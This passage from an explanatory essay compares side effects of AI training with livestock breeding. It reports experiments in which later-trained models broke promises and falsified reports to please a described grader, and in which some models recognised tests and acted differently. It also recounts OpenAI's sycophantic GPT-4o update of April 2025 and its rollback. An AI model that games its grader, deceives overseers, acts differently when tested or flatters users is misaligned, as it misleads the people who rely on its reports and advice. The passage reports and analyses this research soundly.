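| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise much more often than the early one when its training documents described a grader that wanted the task completed, but less often when they described a grader that valued honesty. The grader's supposed wishes therefore had more influence on the late model than on the early one. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

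Højmark and colleagues tested whether later models had become more responsive to authority in general by giving them harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. The tests put the grader's preferences in conflict with those of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. On average over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of the other three changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tests but uncertain on others. This run had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the publicly released o3.

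This result has no equivalent in breeding, because animals don't know about the index used to rank them. Some models in these experiments identified the conflict between grader and user as a test and followed the user's preference for that reason.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One side effect reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

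| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| 25 April | The release is complete |
| 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its standing instructions that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The effect is much like adding a new trait to a selection index, which reduces the weight on an old one.

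The warning signs also resembled those in livestock breeding. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but none of the tests required before release measured it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because it did well on standard tests and people in a small trial liked it. That trial was poor evidence of safety, since people are likely to approve of a model that flatters them.

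OpenAI noticed the problem about three days after the release began and removed the update within two more days. In livestock, detecting side effects took roughly 30 to 45 years, and removing the halothane gene from most pig herds took about ten. OpenAI's new standing instructions worked like husbandry compensation, reducing the harm without changing the model. OpenAI then restored the old model, which breeders cannot do with a herd.

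The comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should. The livestock lags run from the start of intensive selection, while the three days run from the release. OpenAI had been using reward signals to shape GPT-4o for much longer, and restoring the previous version removed only the sycophancy that the update had added. Side effects can also spread faster in AI. A new broiler line takes four years to reach farms, while OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

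The update also changed the model suddenly, so users could compare it with the version they had used the week before. The closest livestock case is the Ross rooster of 2014. A large customer noticed its fertility problem, and the breeder could supply another male. Dairy cows, by contrast, lost their fertility gradually. If a model became slightly more flattering with each of twenty updates, users would have no sudden change to complain about, and their ratings might improve every time.
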